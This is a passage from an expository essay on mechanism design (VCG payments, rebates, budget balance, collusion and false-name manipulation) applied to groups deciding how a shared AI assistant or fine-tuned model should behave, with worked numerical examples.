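This works well when people compete for something only one of them can have. Suppose four researchers bid 10, 8, 5 and 4 dollars for an hour on a shared computer. The highest bidder wins and pays 8 dollars. Whatever either of the top two had bid, the operator would have collected at least 5 dollars, so each gets back a quarter of that, or 1.25 dollars. For each of the other two, the minimum is 8 dollars, so each gets back 2 dollars. The operator returns 6.50 dollars in total and keeps 1.50. With $n$ bidders, it keeps $2/n$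 times the gap between the second-highest and third-highest bids, which shrinks towards zero as more people take part.

For Ana, Ben and Chloe the rebate is zero. If Ana had reported 100 dollars for C and nothing for the other options, C would have won even if any one of the three had stayed silent, so nobody would have paid anything. Ben or Chloe could have done the same by reporting 100 for B. Each person could therefore have reduced the operator's revenue to zero, so none of it is independent of that person's report. A ceiling of 10 dollars on reports doesn't change this, because a report of 10 is enough to make the same options win.

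Users of a shared assistant might all agree, and then none of them owes anything. This differs from sharing a computer, where two researchers can't both have the same hour. Cavallo proves that if valuations are unrestricted, no rebate is possible without giving up at least one of four properties: picking the best option, honesty, the guarantee that nobody loses by taking part, or the guarantee that the operator never has to add money.

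### Guo's result for yes-or-no projects

Researchers who drop the guarantee about taking part have made some progress on a simpler problem, in which a group must decide whether to buy something that everyone will share. Each person reports how much the project is worth to them, as a single number that can't be negative. If the group decides against it, each person keeps an equal share of what it would have cost.

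VCG can take most of the value when a group decides whether to fund a shared project. Suppose ten people consider a tool that costs 1,000 dollars. One values it at 1,000 and the other nine have no use for it. The total just reaches the cost, so they buy it. VCG then charges the person who wanted it 900 dollars, because each of the other nine would have kept 100 dollars without the purchase. That leaves the group with 100 of the 1,000 dollars in value. Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues, in *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems*, note that VCG can collect up to $(n-1)/n$ of the total value from a group of $n$ people, and that Cavallo's rebate is always zero in these problems. They found a better payment rule for three people that always leaves the group at least two-thirds of the best possible total. They also proved an upper limit on what any such rule can guarantee. The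 limit approaches 100 per cent as the group grows, and they conjectured that some rule reaches it.

Guo proved in October 2026 that the guarantee can approach 100 per cent, whereas the best earlier guarantee for arbitrary values approached 50 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the construction and a first proof, which Guo then rewrote to make it readable.

The method starts from the payments that would balance exactly. These depend on the shortfall, the amount by which the reported total falls below the cost. The true shortfall depends on every person's report, and a person's payment must not depend on their own. The operator therefore estimates the shortfall for each person from the other reports. Suppose a tool costs 10 dollars, and Ana, Ben and Chloe report values of 1, 3 and 4 dollars, so the shortfall is 2 dollars. For each person, the operator replaces that person's report with each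 of the other two in turn and averages the results.

| Payment for | Others' total | Totals after filling in | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 10 or 11 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 or 9 | 2.50 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 or 7 | 4 |

The three estimates average 2.17, which is slightly too high. The error comes from Ana's row, where a total of 11 counts as a shortfall of 0 instead of −1. With these estimates, the operator would keep 33 cents.

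In a large group such errors add up. An average error as big as the average report could cost the group everything. But the size of the error depends on the total in a known way, so the operator can estimate the error by the same method and correct for it, then estimate the error that remains, and so on. After $m$ rounds, apart from a small extra cost for leaving out each person's own report, the average error is at most the average report divided by

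$$1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1m .$$

That sum grows without limit, though very slowly. Finally, the operator adds a small surcharge, also based only on the others' reports, so that it never runs a deficit. The surcharge can double the loss. For $n$ people, the guaranteed share of the best possible total is

$$1-O\!\left(\frac{1}{\log\log n}\right).$$

For a billion people, $\log\log n$ is about 3, and Guo's exact bound guarantees roughly 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the older mechanism. The new bound overtakes the old one only at around 150 trillion people, and it guarantees nothing below about ten thousand. The mechanism may do much better in practice than its bound, but for now the theorem settles a question about the limit as the number of people grows and gives an operator little reason to use the mechanism.

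Smaller groups have better options. In *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Guo (2023) trained small neural networks to set the payments. The resulting rules guarantee about 67 per cent of the best total for four people, 71 per cent for five and 68.5 per cent for ten, whereas VCG guarantees 10 per cent for ten people. He calculated the worst cases exactly, which matters because random tests miss them. For example, the rule for ten people never fell below 76.5 per cent on 10,000 random sets of reports.

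Wang, Zuo and Guo (2021), in *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks*, describe a network for ten people that looked excellent on random reports. When they used a second network to search for difficult reports, they found that the payment rule could need a subsidy of about six times the total value of the decision. Their networks come close to the theoretical best if the aim is only to do well on average and the designer knows how values are distributed.

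None of these payment rules would help Ana, Ben and Chloe choose between A, B and C, because the method adds up one number per person, and they have three options and several numbers each. The method also excludes anyone who would pay to avoid the project, as Ana would if her employer bought an assistant she disliked. Guo suggests that his correction method might work for other problems where the ideal payment to a person depends on a total that can't be used to calculate it, but he hasn't pursued this.

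### Leaving one person out

The operator can pay out exactly what it collects if it doesn't always have to choose the best option. Boi Faltings, a computer scientist, proposed picking one person at random and ignoring their report. The others use VCG among themselves, and the excluded person receives all the money they pay. The excluded person can't gain by lying because their report has no effect, and the others can't because they face ordinary VCG payments.

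The table shows what happens to our three colleagues.

| Left out | Choice | Total value | Money that person receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | C | 13 | 0 |
| Ben | A or B (a tie) | 10 or 15 | 5 |
| Chloe | B | 15 | 7 |

If the operator breaks ties in favour of B, the group gets 14.33 dollars on average, compared with 11 under VCG and 13 from installing C without asking anyone. If ties go to A, the average is 12.67, slightly less than C gives.

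Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues prove in *Budget-Balanced and Nearly Efficient Randomized Mechanisms* that, for any number of options, this method delivers at least $(n-1)/n$ of the best possible total on average, as long as no option has a negative value for anyone. That is at least 90 per cent with ten hospitals and 99.9 per cent with a thousand users. For large groups, this guarantee is far better than any yet proved for rebates that always preserve the best choice.

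Nath and Sandholm (2016) prove in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* that any rule without randomness that is truthful, balances exactly and treats all options alike must ignore at least one person completely. Their proof assumes that people's values lie within a fixed range. The best such rule ignores exactly one person and weights the rest equally. In the worst case it loses as much as one person's values can vary, so the loss per person shrinks as the group grows. Nath and Sandholm also tested leaving out a random person, using real ratings of films and jokes and groups of 10 to 210 people. The average loss was between 5 and 100 times smaller than the worst case.

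I think this is the most practical way for a large group to keep its money, but it is harder to accept in a small group. A hospital left out by the draw will work for years with a model it had no say in, and the payment may not make up for that. The payments are also very uneven, since Chloe gets 7 dollars if the draw leaves her out and may have to pay if it doesn't. Guo and colleagues describe a version in which everyone pays or receives an average over the possible draws. The payments still balance exactly, but honesty is then best only on average.

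### Balancing the books with shared beliefs

Payments can also balance exactly if the operator accepts a weaker kind of honesty. In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet studied mechanisms in which honesty is best on average if everyone else is honest. Kenneth Arrow published a similar scheme the same year. In these schemes, the operator pays people for the expected effect of their reports on others, instead of the actual effect.

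Let $G_i(\hat v_i)$ be the average total value to everyone except $i$ when $i$ reports $\hat v_i$, calculated from the probabilities of the others' valuations. Person $i$ pays

$$p_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne i}G_k(\hat v_k)-G_i(\hat v_i).$$

Each person receives their own $G_i$, and the others cover it in equal shares, so the payments always add up to zero. The shares a person covers depend only on the others' reports, so on average, an honest person's value plus $G_i$ equals the group's total value, apart from an amount that the person can't change. VCG works because of the same alignment, but here it holds only on average.

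In Csóka's example, each colleague is equally likely to want the optional feature or not, independently of the others. If Ana says no, the operator switches it on only when both colleagues want it, and they gain 5 dollars between them on average. If she says yes, they gain 7 dollars on average. A yes should therefore earn her 2 dollars more than a no, so in effect each person who says yes collects 1 dollar from each colleague. If Ana dislikes the feature, a false yes raises the chance that the operator switches it on from 25 to 75 per cent. That costs her 3 dollars on average and earns her only 2, so she says no.

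Her honesty depends on what she believes about her colleagues. If she thinks each one is 90 per cent likely to want the feature, her answer will matter only 18 per cent of the time. A false yes then costs her 1.08 dollars on average and still earns her 2 dollars. If she overhears both colleagues saying they want it, the lie costs her nothing. The operator and all the users must therefore agree on the probabilities, and nobody may learn much about what the others want before reporting. That is hard to arrange in an office where three people share an assistant.

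An AI provider could estimate the probabilities from its records of what earlier users wanted, but Cavallo warns that learning them from previous rounds of the same mechanism creates serious incentive problems. If the provider bases this year's payments on last year's reports, hospitals that return every year have a reason to distort what they report now. The provider could avoid this by using data from people who have no stake in the decision but resemble those who do.

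The scheme can also leave someone worse off than if the group had never considered the question. If Ana dislikes the feature and reports honestly, then before she knows what her colleagues want, she expects to lose $1.50 from having the feature and pay her colleagues another $1, so she would rather not take part.

Csóka describes a variant that protects people better against surprises. The operator takes the reports one at a time. Whenever a report changes what another person can expect to get, that person pays the reporter for the gain or receives compensation for the loss. If Ana is honest, she gets an average of 3 dollars across her two possible valuations, whatever her colleagues report. Under the older scheme, she averages 5 dollars if exactly one of them reports wanting the feature and 1 dollar otherwise. But the operator still needs the right probabilities to calculate the payments.

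### When the provider keeps the money

Letting the provider keep the money avoids all these complications. No value is lost, because the 4 dollars Ana pays help cover the provider's costs. If users already pay a subscription, the provider can lower it by the amount it expects to collect. It has to set this discount before anyone reports, because a discount based on the amount actually collected would be a rebate, and Ben would again have a reason to inflate Ana's bill.

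But a provider in this position has little interest in returning the money. Cavallo cites a proof that VCG collects at least as much as any other truthful mechanism that picks the best option and never leaves an honest participant with a loss. A provider that sets up the decision can collect still more from Ana, Ben and Chloe without misstating a bill.

| What the provider does | Choice | Total value | Collected | Left for the users |
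|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers A, B and C with equal weights | B | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Withholds B | C | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Gives Ana double weight | B | 15 | 9 | 6 |

If the provider withholds B, the compromise option, Ben pays 5 dollars and Chloe pays 2 for overruling Ana. Both prefer C to B, but after these payments all three users are worse off than they were with B. Doubling Ana's weight leaves the choice unchanged but, as in the earlier example, also makes Ben and Chloe pay. Honest reporting is every user's best strategy in all three rows, but this guarantee covers the users' reports under a given set of options and weights, and the provider picks both.

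Disagreement between users produces most of the charges, so a provider also gains by making people with opposed tastes share a model. In the example where two equally large groups fine-tune a model with only two possible replies, Sun and colleagues' formula charges them 0.24 in total if they want different replies and 0.14 if they want the same one. Separate models would suit the opposed groups better, but the provider could not then charge either group for its influence on the other's model.

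Publishing the options and weights in advance helps only if the provider doesn't already know roughly what people want, and a company that sees their conversations probably does. It would be safer if the users, or someone they trust, drew up the list of options, and the provider earned a flat fee while the VCG money went elsewhere. But then the group loses its 4 dollars again, unless the recipient is someone the users would have paid anyway. Competition may protect hospitals better, because they can compare contracts before they sign and refuse one that lets the provider change the options later. Ana, Ben and Chloe don't have that choice, because they have to use whatever assistant their employer chooses.

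## Collusion and false identities

Under VCG payments, Ben can't gain by lying alone, but he can still gain by lying together with Chloe. If each reports 100 dollars for option C and reports their other values honestly, C wins with a total of 200 dollars and nobody pays anything.

| | Honest reports | Ben and Chloe each report 100 for C |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | B | C |
| Ana's value minus payment | 2 | 0 |
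| Ben's value minus payment | 5 | 8 |
| Chloe's value minus payment | 4 | 5 |
| Operator collects | 4 | 0 |
| Total value | 15 | 13 |

This is collusion. Ben can get the same result without Chloe's help by opening a second account for an invented colleague, Dan. If Ben and "Dan" each report 100 for C, C wins again and neither account pays. Economists call this false-name manipulation, and computer scientists call it a Sybil attack.

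### Why the charge disappears

To calculate Ben's charge, the operator removes only his report. When he colludes with Chloe, the remaining totals are 10 for A, 10 for B and 100 for C. C would still win, so Ben owes nothing, and Chloe owes nothing for the same reason. The operator never removes both reports at once. If it did, A would win, and Ana would get an option worth 10 dollars to her instead of C, which is worth nothing to her.

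The lies don't have to be large. If Ben reports 11 for C and Chloe reports 10, C still wins and they still pay nothing. With a false account, Ben's lie can be even smaller. He can raise his figure for C from 8 to 10 and have Dan report 5, which is what Chloe honestly reports.

An operator that knew Ben and Chloe were working together could treat them as one participant. The pair would then owe 10 dollars for C and 4 for B. C is worth 13 to them and B is worth 9, so they would do better with B and have no reason to lie. Green and Laffont (1979) point out in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* that this works whenever the operator knows who is colluding with whom. But Ben and Chloe have a good reason to hide their collusion, because as separate participants they get B for free.

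Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* describes a similar problem in auctions. Two firms each value a single radio licence at 2 billion dollars, and a rival will pay 2 billion for a pair of licences but nothing for one. Under VCG, the two firms win a licence each and pay nothing. If they merged before the auction, they would pay 2 billion.

### Why other payments don't help

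Green and Laffont prove that no truthful mechanism that always picks the option with the highest total value can also resist coalitions. Bennett and Conn had independently proved that no such mechanism can resist coalitions of all sizes at once. Green and Laffont's result is stronger because it shows that the designer can't protect against coalitions of even one chosen size.

The proof for pairs is short. Suppose a new feature affects only Ben and Chloe, and the operator adds it unless their total value is negative. Their decision harms nobody else, so their joint payment must be the same amount $K$ whatever they report. Otherwise they could sometimes gain by misreporting together. But a mechanism that keeps each of them honest individually must have the Groves form. If the feature goes ahead, Ben receives Chloe's reported value, plus an amount $g$ that depends only on her report. Chloe receives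 Ben's reported value, plus an amount $h$ that depends only on his. Four cases are enough to produce a contradiction:

| Ben's value | Chloe's value | Their joint payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $2+g(1)+h(1)=K$ |
| −1 | −1 | $g(-1)+h(-1)=K$ |
| 1 | −1 | $g(-1)+h(1)=K$ |
| −1 | 1 | $g(1)+h(-1)=K$ |

The first two rows add up to $2K$, and so do the last two. But the first two contain the same $g$ and $h$ terms as the last two, plus an extra 2.

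Collusion can also take the form of a bribe. Ana could offer Ben 1 dollar to report 4 for C instead of 8. B would still win, but Ben and Chloe's reports would add up to the same total for B as for C, so Ana's bill would fall from 4 dollars to nothing. She and Ben would both be better off, at the operator's expense.

In *Bribeproof mechanisms for two-values domains*, Mihalák, Penna and Widmayer (2018) cite proofs that if people's valuations can vary widely enough, the only mechanisms immune to bribes choose the same outcome whatever anyone reports. They find exceptions when each person has only two possible values. One condition is that nobody can change another person's allocation by more than they change their own.

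A feature that is switched on or off for everybody meets that condition. Suppose, as in Csóka's example, each colleague either values the feature at 10 dollars or would pay 6 to avoid it. Mihalák and colleagues' method would charge everyone 2 dollars whenever the operator switches it on. A supporter then gains 8 dollars and an opponent loses 8, so neither can profitably pay the other to change sides. But this protection is fragile, because a supporter who valued the feature at 14 dollars would gain 12 and could pay an opponent 9 to say yes.

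### Risk and numbers

Colluders have to guess what everyone else will report. In an example from Green and Laffont, a project would cost one person 3 dollars and is worth 1 dollar each to two others. If the two supporters each report a value of 3, the project goes ahead and they pay nothing. But if the opponent reports a loss of 5 instead, the project still goes ahead and each supporter pays 2 dollars for something worth 1. A bigger lie makes the project more likely to go ahead, but the supporters lose more if the opponent reports a larger loss than they expected.

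In a large group, a small coalition also rarely changes the decision. Green and Laffont assume that the total of everybody else's values follows a bell curve centred on zero, which widens as the population $N$ grows. The best lie is then for each member to report the whole coalition's value, so four people who each value a project at 2 dollars would each report 8. The gain per member is at most of order

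$$\frac{nV^2}{\sqrt N},$$

where $n$ is the number of members and $V$ is their total value. If everyone in the coalition cares equally, doubling its size multiplies this bound by eight, while quadrupling the population only halves it.

As the population grows, the probability that any coalition smaller than the sixth root of the population can gain a noticeable amount per member approaches zero. The paper's introduction gives the limit as the square root, but the proof supports only the sixth root. For a population of one million, that limit is 10 people, so the result gives little reassurance about a campaign with thousands of members.

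For larger coalitions, Green and Laffont rely on practical obstacles. Members have to find each other and enforce their agreement, their exaggerated reports are easy to recognize, and the authorities can infiltrate the coalition. Some of these obstacles are weaker for an online AI service, because someone could tell thousands of users what to report in one public post. If many people let the same company's AI agent report for them, the company could coordinate their reports without telling them.

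### Whether colluders would betray each other

Wagner and Meir (2023) are more hopeful, arguing in *Strategy-proof Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism* that groups are unlikely to collude. In their model, residents decide how to divide a public budget and how much tax to pay towards it. The result depends on the average of their reported preferences, so under some assumptions every misreport changes it, which makes honesty strictly better than any lie. A group can still gain by lying together, but each member would gain more by secretly reporting the truth, so Wagner and Meir conclude that the members couldn't trust each other.

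Ben and Chloe don't face that temptation. If Ben breaks the agreement and reports his honest 8 for C, C still wins because of Chloe's 100. He gets 8 dollars of value and pays nothing, the same as if he had kept his word. Chloe would owe 3 dollars, leaving her with 2 instead of 5, but that doesn't benefit Ben. Likewise, if Chloe breaks the agreement, Ben owes 5 dollars and she gains nothing. As long as both lie, neither pays anything, so neither has a reason to stop.

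Wagner and Meir's argument fails here because, with only three options, most changes to a report don't affect the choice. Auctions show a similar pattern. According to *Bidder collusion* (2006), a cartel that can't control its members' bids can still eliminate all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in an auction where winners pay what they bid.

Fine-tuning is closer to the budgeting model, since a small change in a report can change the trained model. But participants who collude may gain very little by defecting. In an example using Sun and colleagues' payment formula, with two possible replies and a penalty weight of 1, two hospitals with one member each want reply 1, and a third wants reply 2. If all three report honestly, the first two each get a net value of 0.62. If those two agree to claim five members each, they each get 0.98. A hospital that then secretly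 reports its true size gains only another 0.006, while its partner drops to 0.34. Two hospitals that expect to work together again would probably not risk their partnership for such a small gain.

### A rule that protects the outsiders

Csóka's variant of the scheme based on shared beliefs, in which people settle up directly for the expected effects of their reports on each other, resists collusion in a different way. In the example of the optional feature, it guarantees an honest colleague an average of 3 dollars, whatever the other two report. The three together can't average more than 9 dollars, so if Ana is honest, Ben and Chloe together can't average more than the 6 they already get by being honest.

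The older scheme by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet has no such guarantee. Csóka shows that under this scheme, a colleague who dislikes the feature and one who wants it can gain by both saying yes. Together they get 6 dollars instead of 1 if the third colleague is against the feature, and 4 instead of 3 if the third is in favour.

Besides the right probabilities, Csóka's rule requires that the colleagues' values be independent and that the list of participants be fixed in advance. The colluders also must not know what the outsiders want. Suppose all three colleagues dislike the feature, and Ben and Chloe have heard Ana complain about it. If Ben falsely says yes, the feature stays off, but under the version of the rule that treats everyone alike, Ana and Chloe each pay him 3 dollars. Ben and Chloe together gain 3 dollars at Ana's expense.

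If Ben and Chloe didn't know whether Ana wanted the feature, the same lie would lose them 1 dollar on average. Half the time she would want it, and Ben's false yes would make the operator switch it on, so the pair would lose 11 dollars instead of 6, which is 5 dollars worse. The other half of the time, they would gain 3 dollars. The rule therefore suits strangers better than three people who share an office, who are more likely to know each other's wishes.

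Csóka also describes payments within the VCG family that offer the same individual guarantees. Honesty is then each person's best strategy even if the operator has the probabilities wrong. But these payments rule out profitable collusion only if nobody bases a report on anyone else's actual value, including a fellow colluder's. If all three colleagues tell each other their values before reporting, they can average 15 dollars instead of 9, with the operator paying the difference.

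*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) addresses decisions that unfold over time. Participants first report what they expect, so the probabilities need not be known in advance, but the guarantees then hold only approximately.

### False names in auctions

Yuko Sakurai, Makoto Yokoo and Shigeo Matsubara showed in 1999 that bidders can gain by using false names in VCG auctions of several items. Ausubel and Milgrom give an example with two licences. One bidder will pay 2 billion dollars for the pair and nothing for a single licence. Another values each licence at half a billion, so it should lose. But it enters under two names, bids 2 billion for one licence under each, and wins both. Removing either name would free only one licence, which the rival couldn't use alone, so neither name pays anything. Two separate losing bidders could do the same by colluding.

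They prove that neither trick works if the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes a bidder want less of another. If even one bidder may have other preferences, and bidders may also value each item independently of the others, both tricks succeed in some cases.

False names can also reduce a winner's bill without changing who wins. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives an example in which two bidders each want a pair of identical items, worth 0.8 to the first bidder and 1.0 to the second. The second bidder wins and pays 0.8 if it uses one name. If it uses two names, each bidding 0.5 for one item, it still wins both items but pays 0.3 for each, or 0.6 in total.

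Bidding under two names can also backfire. If the rival wants only one item and values it at 0.4, the bidder pays 0.4 for the pair under one name but 0.8 under two, because the bid under each name separately keeps the rival from getting an item. A bidder who doesn't know what the rival wants may therefore prefer to be honest. Gafni and colleagues prove that, with two bidders and two identical items, honest bidding under one name is an equilibrium if each bidder has at least a two-thirds chance of wanting only one item, however the value per item is distributed. With three or more bidders, no such general threshold exists.

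A designer could instead choose an auction in which false names never help, but that can be expensive. Gafni and colleagues cite a proof that, under reasonable conditions, any such auction with $m$ items can in the worst case achieve no more than

$$\frac{2}{m+1}$$

of the best possible total value. That is two-thirds with two items and one-fifth with nine.

### Why a shared decision is more exposed

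The two-thirds threshold doesn't apply to a shared assistant, because all of Ana's accounts get the same option and she can divide her valuation among them without risk. In an auction, by contrast, two names that win one item each may take items from two different rivals.

| Ana's accounts | What each account reports for A, B and C | Choice | Ana pays in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 6, 0 | B | 4 |
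| 2 | 5, 3, 0 | B | 2 |
| 3 | 3.33, 2, 0 | B | 0 |

This works for any number of options. Let $v(x)$ be a person's value for option $x$, $R(x)$ the others' total for it, and $a$ the winning option. An account that holds a share $s$ of the person's valuation pays

$$L(s)=\max_x\big[R(x)+(1-s)v(x)\big]-\big[R(a)+(1-s)v(a)\big].$$

This function is convex because it is the maximum of several straight-line functions minus another straight-line function. Since $L(0)=0$ as well, $L(1/k)\le L(1)/k$, so $k$ equal accounts together never pay more than one account would. Unless the winner is tied with another option, using enough accounts reduces the total payment to zero.

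When accounts are free, splitting is always at least as good as reporting under one name, whatever a person believes about the others. Splitting alone doesn't harm the choice, and it lets the group keep money that the operator would otherwise collect. But Ben can also use extra accounts to escape the charge that would otherwise deter him from exaggerating.

The same weakness affects fine-tuning. In the earlier example of two one-member groups that want opposite replies, claiming two members under one name cut a group's net value from 0.38 to 0.27. If the group instead registers twice, claiming one member each time, it pays 0.22 in total and nets 0.51. With ten registrations, it gets the reply it wants almost every time and pays less than 0.001.

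The condition about substitutes also doesn't protect a shared decision. In auctions, it ensures that a newcomer adds less to the best achievable total when more bidders are already present. The opposite can happen when people share one option. Ben adds 1 dollar to the best total for Ana alone, but 5 dollars to the best total for Ana and Chloe, because he and Chloe want similar things.

The closest published result on false names concerns a good that a group pays for jointly but the provider can withhold from individuals. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) shows that neither VCG nor two other truthful mechanisms for this problem are proof against false names. The $2/(m+1)$ bound doesn't apply directly to a shared assistant, which has no separate items to count.

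Exaggerating under false names is riskier than splitting, because someone else may do the same. Suppose Ben's two accounts, Ben and Dan, each report 100 for C, while Ana and an account she invented each report 100 for A. Chloe honestly reports 5 for C, so C wins by 205 to 200. Each of Ben's accounts owes 95 dollars, so he pays 190 dollars for an outcome worth 8 dollars to him.

*Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (Gafni and Tennenholtz, 2022) proves that sufficient caution can solve this problem in auctions. It considers bidders who don't know the others' bids. To choose between two plans, each bidder looks only at the cases where the plans give different results and picks the plan with the better worst case. These bidders never bid more than the items are worth to them, so VCG finds the best allocation even if they use several names. The result depends on their not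 knowing the others' bids, so caution won't stop Ben if he knows Ana well enough to be sure that she has only one account.

### Identity checks, fees and caps

Checking identities is the most direct remedy for false names. It takes almost no effort in an office, where the employer already knows who works there. A public chatbot would have to collect documents from people who may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and would exclude people who have no documents. Even a perfect check doesn't prevent collusion. If a real colleague doesn't care about the setting, Ben could offer them up to 3 dollars to report 100 for C.

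The operator could instead charge a fee for each account. A second account earns Ben 3 dollars, so a fee of slightly more than 3 would deter him. But Ana gains only 2 dollars by reporting honestly rather than staying silent and getting C for free, so she wouldn't pay the fee. If Ben and Chloe still reported, C would then win without any false accounts. In a large group, where one honest report rarely changes anything, even a small fee could keep most people from reporting. A subscription that people already pay for other reasons avoids this problem, because they would pay more only for extra accounts.

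Caps on reports make an attack require more accounts. Suppose nobody may report more than $K$ dollars for any option, and outsiders together prefer another option to the colluders' favourite by $D$ dollars. To be sure of winning without paying, the colluders need

$$n\ge 1+\frac{D}{K}$$

accounts. Without a cap, two are always enough. With a cap of 10 dollars, Ben and Chloe can still defeat Ana, but colluders facing a hundred people who each care as much as she does would need 101 accounts. A cap therefore does little for a small group, and in a large one it helps only if accounts are hard to get. It also doesn't prevent splitting, since each part of a valuation can stay under the limit.

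The cap also hurts honest people with strong preferences. Suppose Ana values A, B and C at $20, $16 and $0, but cannot report a value above $10.

| Ben and Chloe's totals for A, B and C | Ana's best outcome | What she must report for B, with 10 for A and 0 for C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 13 | B, for a net 8 dollars | more than 8 |
| 4, 6, 10 | A, for a net 14 dollars | less than 8 |

No single report is best in both cases, so she has to guess what the others will report, which VCG was supposed to make unnecessary. Ausubel and Milgrom find the same problem in auctions where budgets limit people's bids.

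The operator could also try to detect collusion. *Collusion-Resistant Auction Design using Side Information* (Kudva, Dowling and Aswani, 2025) uses a machine-learning classifier to flag likely colluders in auctions of identical items. The mechanism sets a price from the unflagged bids and offers flagged bidders only the items that remain. The paper's bounds and simulations indicate that flagging honest bidders does more damage than missing colluders.

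Collusion is probably harder to detect in a shared decision than in an auction. In the VCG auctions that Kudva and colleagues study, colluders bid low to keep prices down, and honest bidders are no worse off. In a shared decision, colluders exaggerate in the same direction, which looks much like sincere agreement. If Ben and Chloe were honest but the operator treated them as a coalition, it would charge them 4 dollars for option B, which they should get for free.

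The right precautions therefore depend on who participates. A provider that fine-tunes a model for ten hospitals can verify each one before signing a contract, so false names should be a minor problem. Collusion is a bigger risk, because the hospitals know each other and can agree on their reports in a single meeting. For a public chatbot, false names are the more urgent problem, because accounts are cheap and one person with many of them doesn't need to find or persuade partners.

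## When money does not measure what people value

Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe each act alone and under one name, the VCG mechanism can pick the wrong option, because it adds up the dollar values they report and a dollar may matter more to one person than to another. People still report honestly in that case. But if the options change how much money matters to someone, as when one way of using AI would eliminate their job, that person can again gain by lying.

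### A dollar that matters twice as much to Ana

Suppose Ana earns much less than her colleagues, so a dollar matters twice as much to her. We can compare the three people's benefits in units, where a dollar is worth 1 unit to Ben and Chloe and 2 units to Ana. The options still bring Ana 10, 6 and 0 units, but she is now willing to pay only half as many dollars for them.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
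| Ana's willingness to pay | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben's willingness to pay | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Chloe's willingness to pay | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total in dollars** | **5** | **12** | **13** |
| **Total in units of benefit** | **10** | **15** | **13** |

C now wins. Ben pays 2 dollars, the others pay nothing, and the group gets 2 units less benefit than it would from B.

Ana can't do better by lying. Lying to get B would cost her 4 dollars, which is worth 8 units of utility to her, and B would bring her only 6 units. Her utility is her benefit minus twice her payment. Dividing that by two gives ordinary quasi-linear utility in dollars, so the usual proof that honest reporting is optimal still applies to her.

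Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018), in *Redistribution through Markets*, point out that the standard model of mechanism design implicitly assumes that everyone values money equally. They study markets where money is worth more to some people than to others, and show that this is equivalent to giving people different weights. Here the operator would count each of Ana's dollars twice. The totals return to 10, 15 and 13, B wins, and Ana pays 2 dollars for something worth 3 dollars to her.

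### What the operator has to know to set weights

The right weight depends on how much a dollar benefits Ana, which we can't infer from her choices. Another person in her place might get only 5, 3 and 0 units from the options and find a dollar worth 1 unit, like everyone else. That person would accept and refuse the same offers as Ana, but C would be the best option for the group, with 13 units to B's 12. Adding prices to comparisons can therefore measure preferences in dollars, but not how much benefit those dollars represent.

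Allen and Rehbeck (2021), in *Obstacles to Redistribution Through Markets and One Solution*, prove a similar result for the markets that Dworczak and colleagues studied. Knowing the demand at every possible price isn't enough to work out the facts about the value of money that the best design depends on. They also show that the problem disappears if the goods vary in some observable measure of quality. But a person would make the same choices if everything, including money, were worth twice as much to them, so any such method has to treat something, perhaps a step up in quality, as equally valuable to everyone. For an AI assistant, that might be faster replies, but only if its users are equally busy.

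Willingness to pay gives a rough clue to how much a person needs money. In the model of Dworczak and colleagues, selling suggests that a person needs money, while buying suggests that they don't. Someone who pays to change a shared assistant is like a buyer. *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) likewise treats willingness to pay as depending on both taste and income, and considers buyers who would pay more partly because money matters less to them.

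An operator might therefore want each dollar of a large report to count for less than each dollar of a small one. With two options, it can add up the square roots of the reported amounts and still make honest reporting each person's best choice. Roberts' theorem rules this out with three or more options if people may value the options in any way.

*Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving broad support more influence. Its model multiplies each side's total value by the effective number of people on that side. Suppose nine people each value a proposal at 4 dollars and one person would pay 100 dollars to stop it. The supporters would lose by 36 to 100 in dollars, but if the effective number is the headcount, they win by 324 to 100. Without identity checks, however, the opponent could spread the 100 dollars over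 four accounts and win by 400 to 324.

There is also a case for counting every dollar equally and leaving inequality to the tax system. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues, 2025) shows that a government that can use a well-designed income tax should not also intervene in particular markets if people's tastes don't affect the value of an extra dollar of income, don't affect the weight the government gives to their welfare, and are unrelated to their earning ability. Tastes in answer length may come close to meeting these conditions. But a company that runs an assistant can't change the income tax, and if taxes leave Ana poor, counting dollars equally leaves her with less say.

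### When the options change what money is worth

Suppose a company is choosing how to use AI for translation, and Ines is one of its translators. Under option a, the company automates her work and lets her go. She has wanted to return to university for years, so she likes this option best if she pays nothing for it, but without a salary each dollar would matter twice as much to her as it does now. Under option b, she gets a dull but well-paid job checking the AI's output, and each dollar would matter half as much as it does now. Under option c, nothing changes.

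If Ines pays $z$ dollars, her utility is $10-2z$ under a, $6-z/2$ under b and $-z$ under c. She would pay up to 5 dollars for a and 12 for b rather than get c for free. The table shows what happens if she reports those amounts.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's willingness to pay | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Everyone else's total | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **11** | **12** | **10** |
| Price to Ines | 4 | 10 | 0 |
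| Her utility at that price | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If she reports honestly, she gets b for 10 dollars and her utility is 1. If she claims that b is worth nothing to her, a wins, she pays 4 dollars and her utility is 2. She would pay more for b than for a only because losing a dollar matters less to her if she has the well-paid job, but at the prices she faces, she prefers a.

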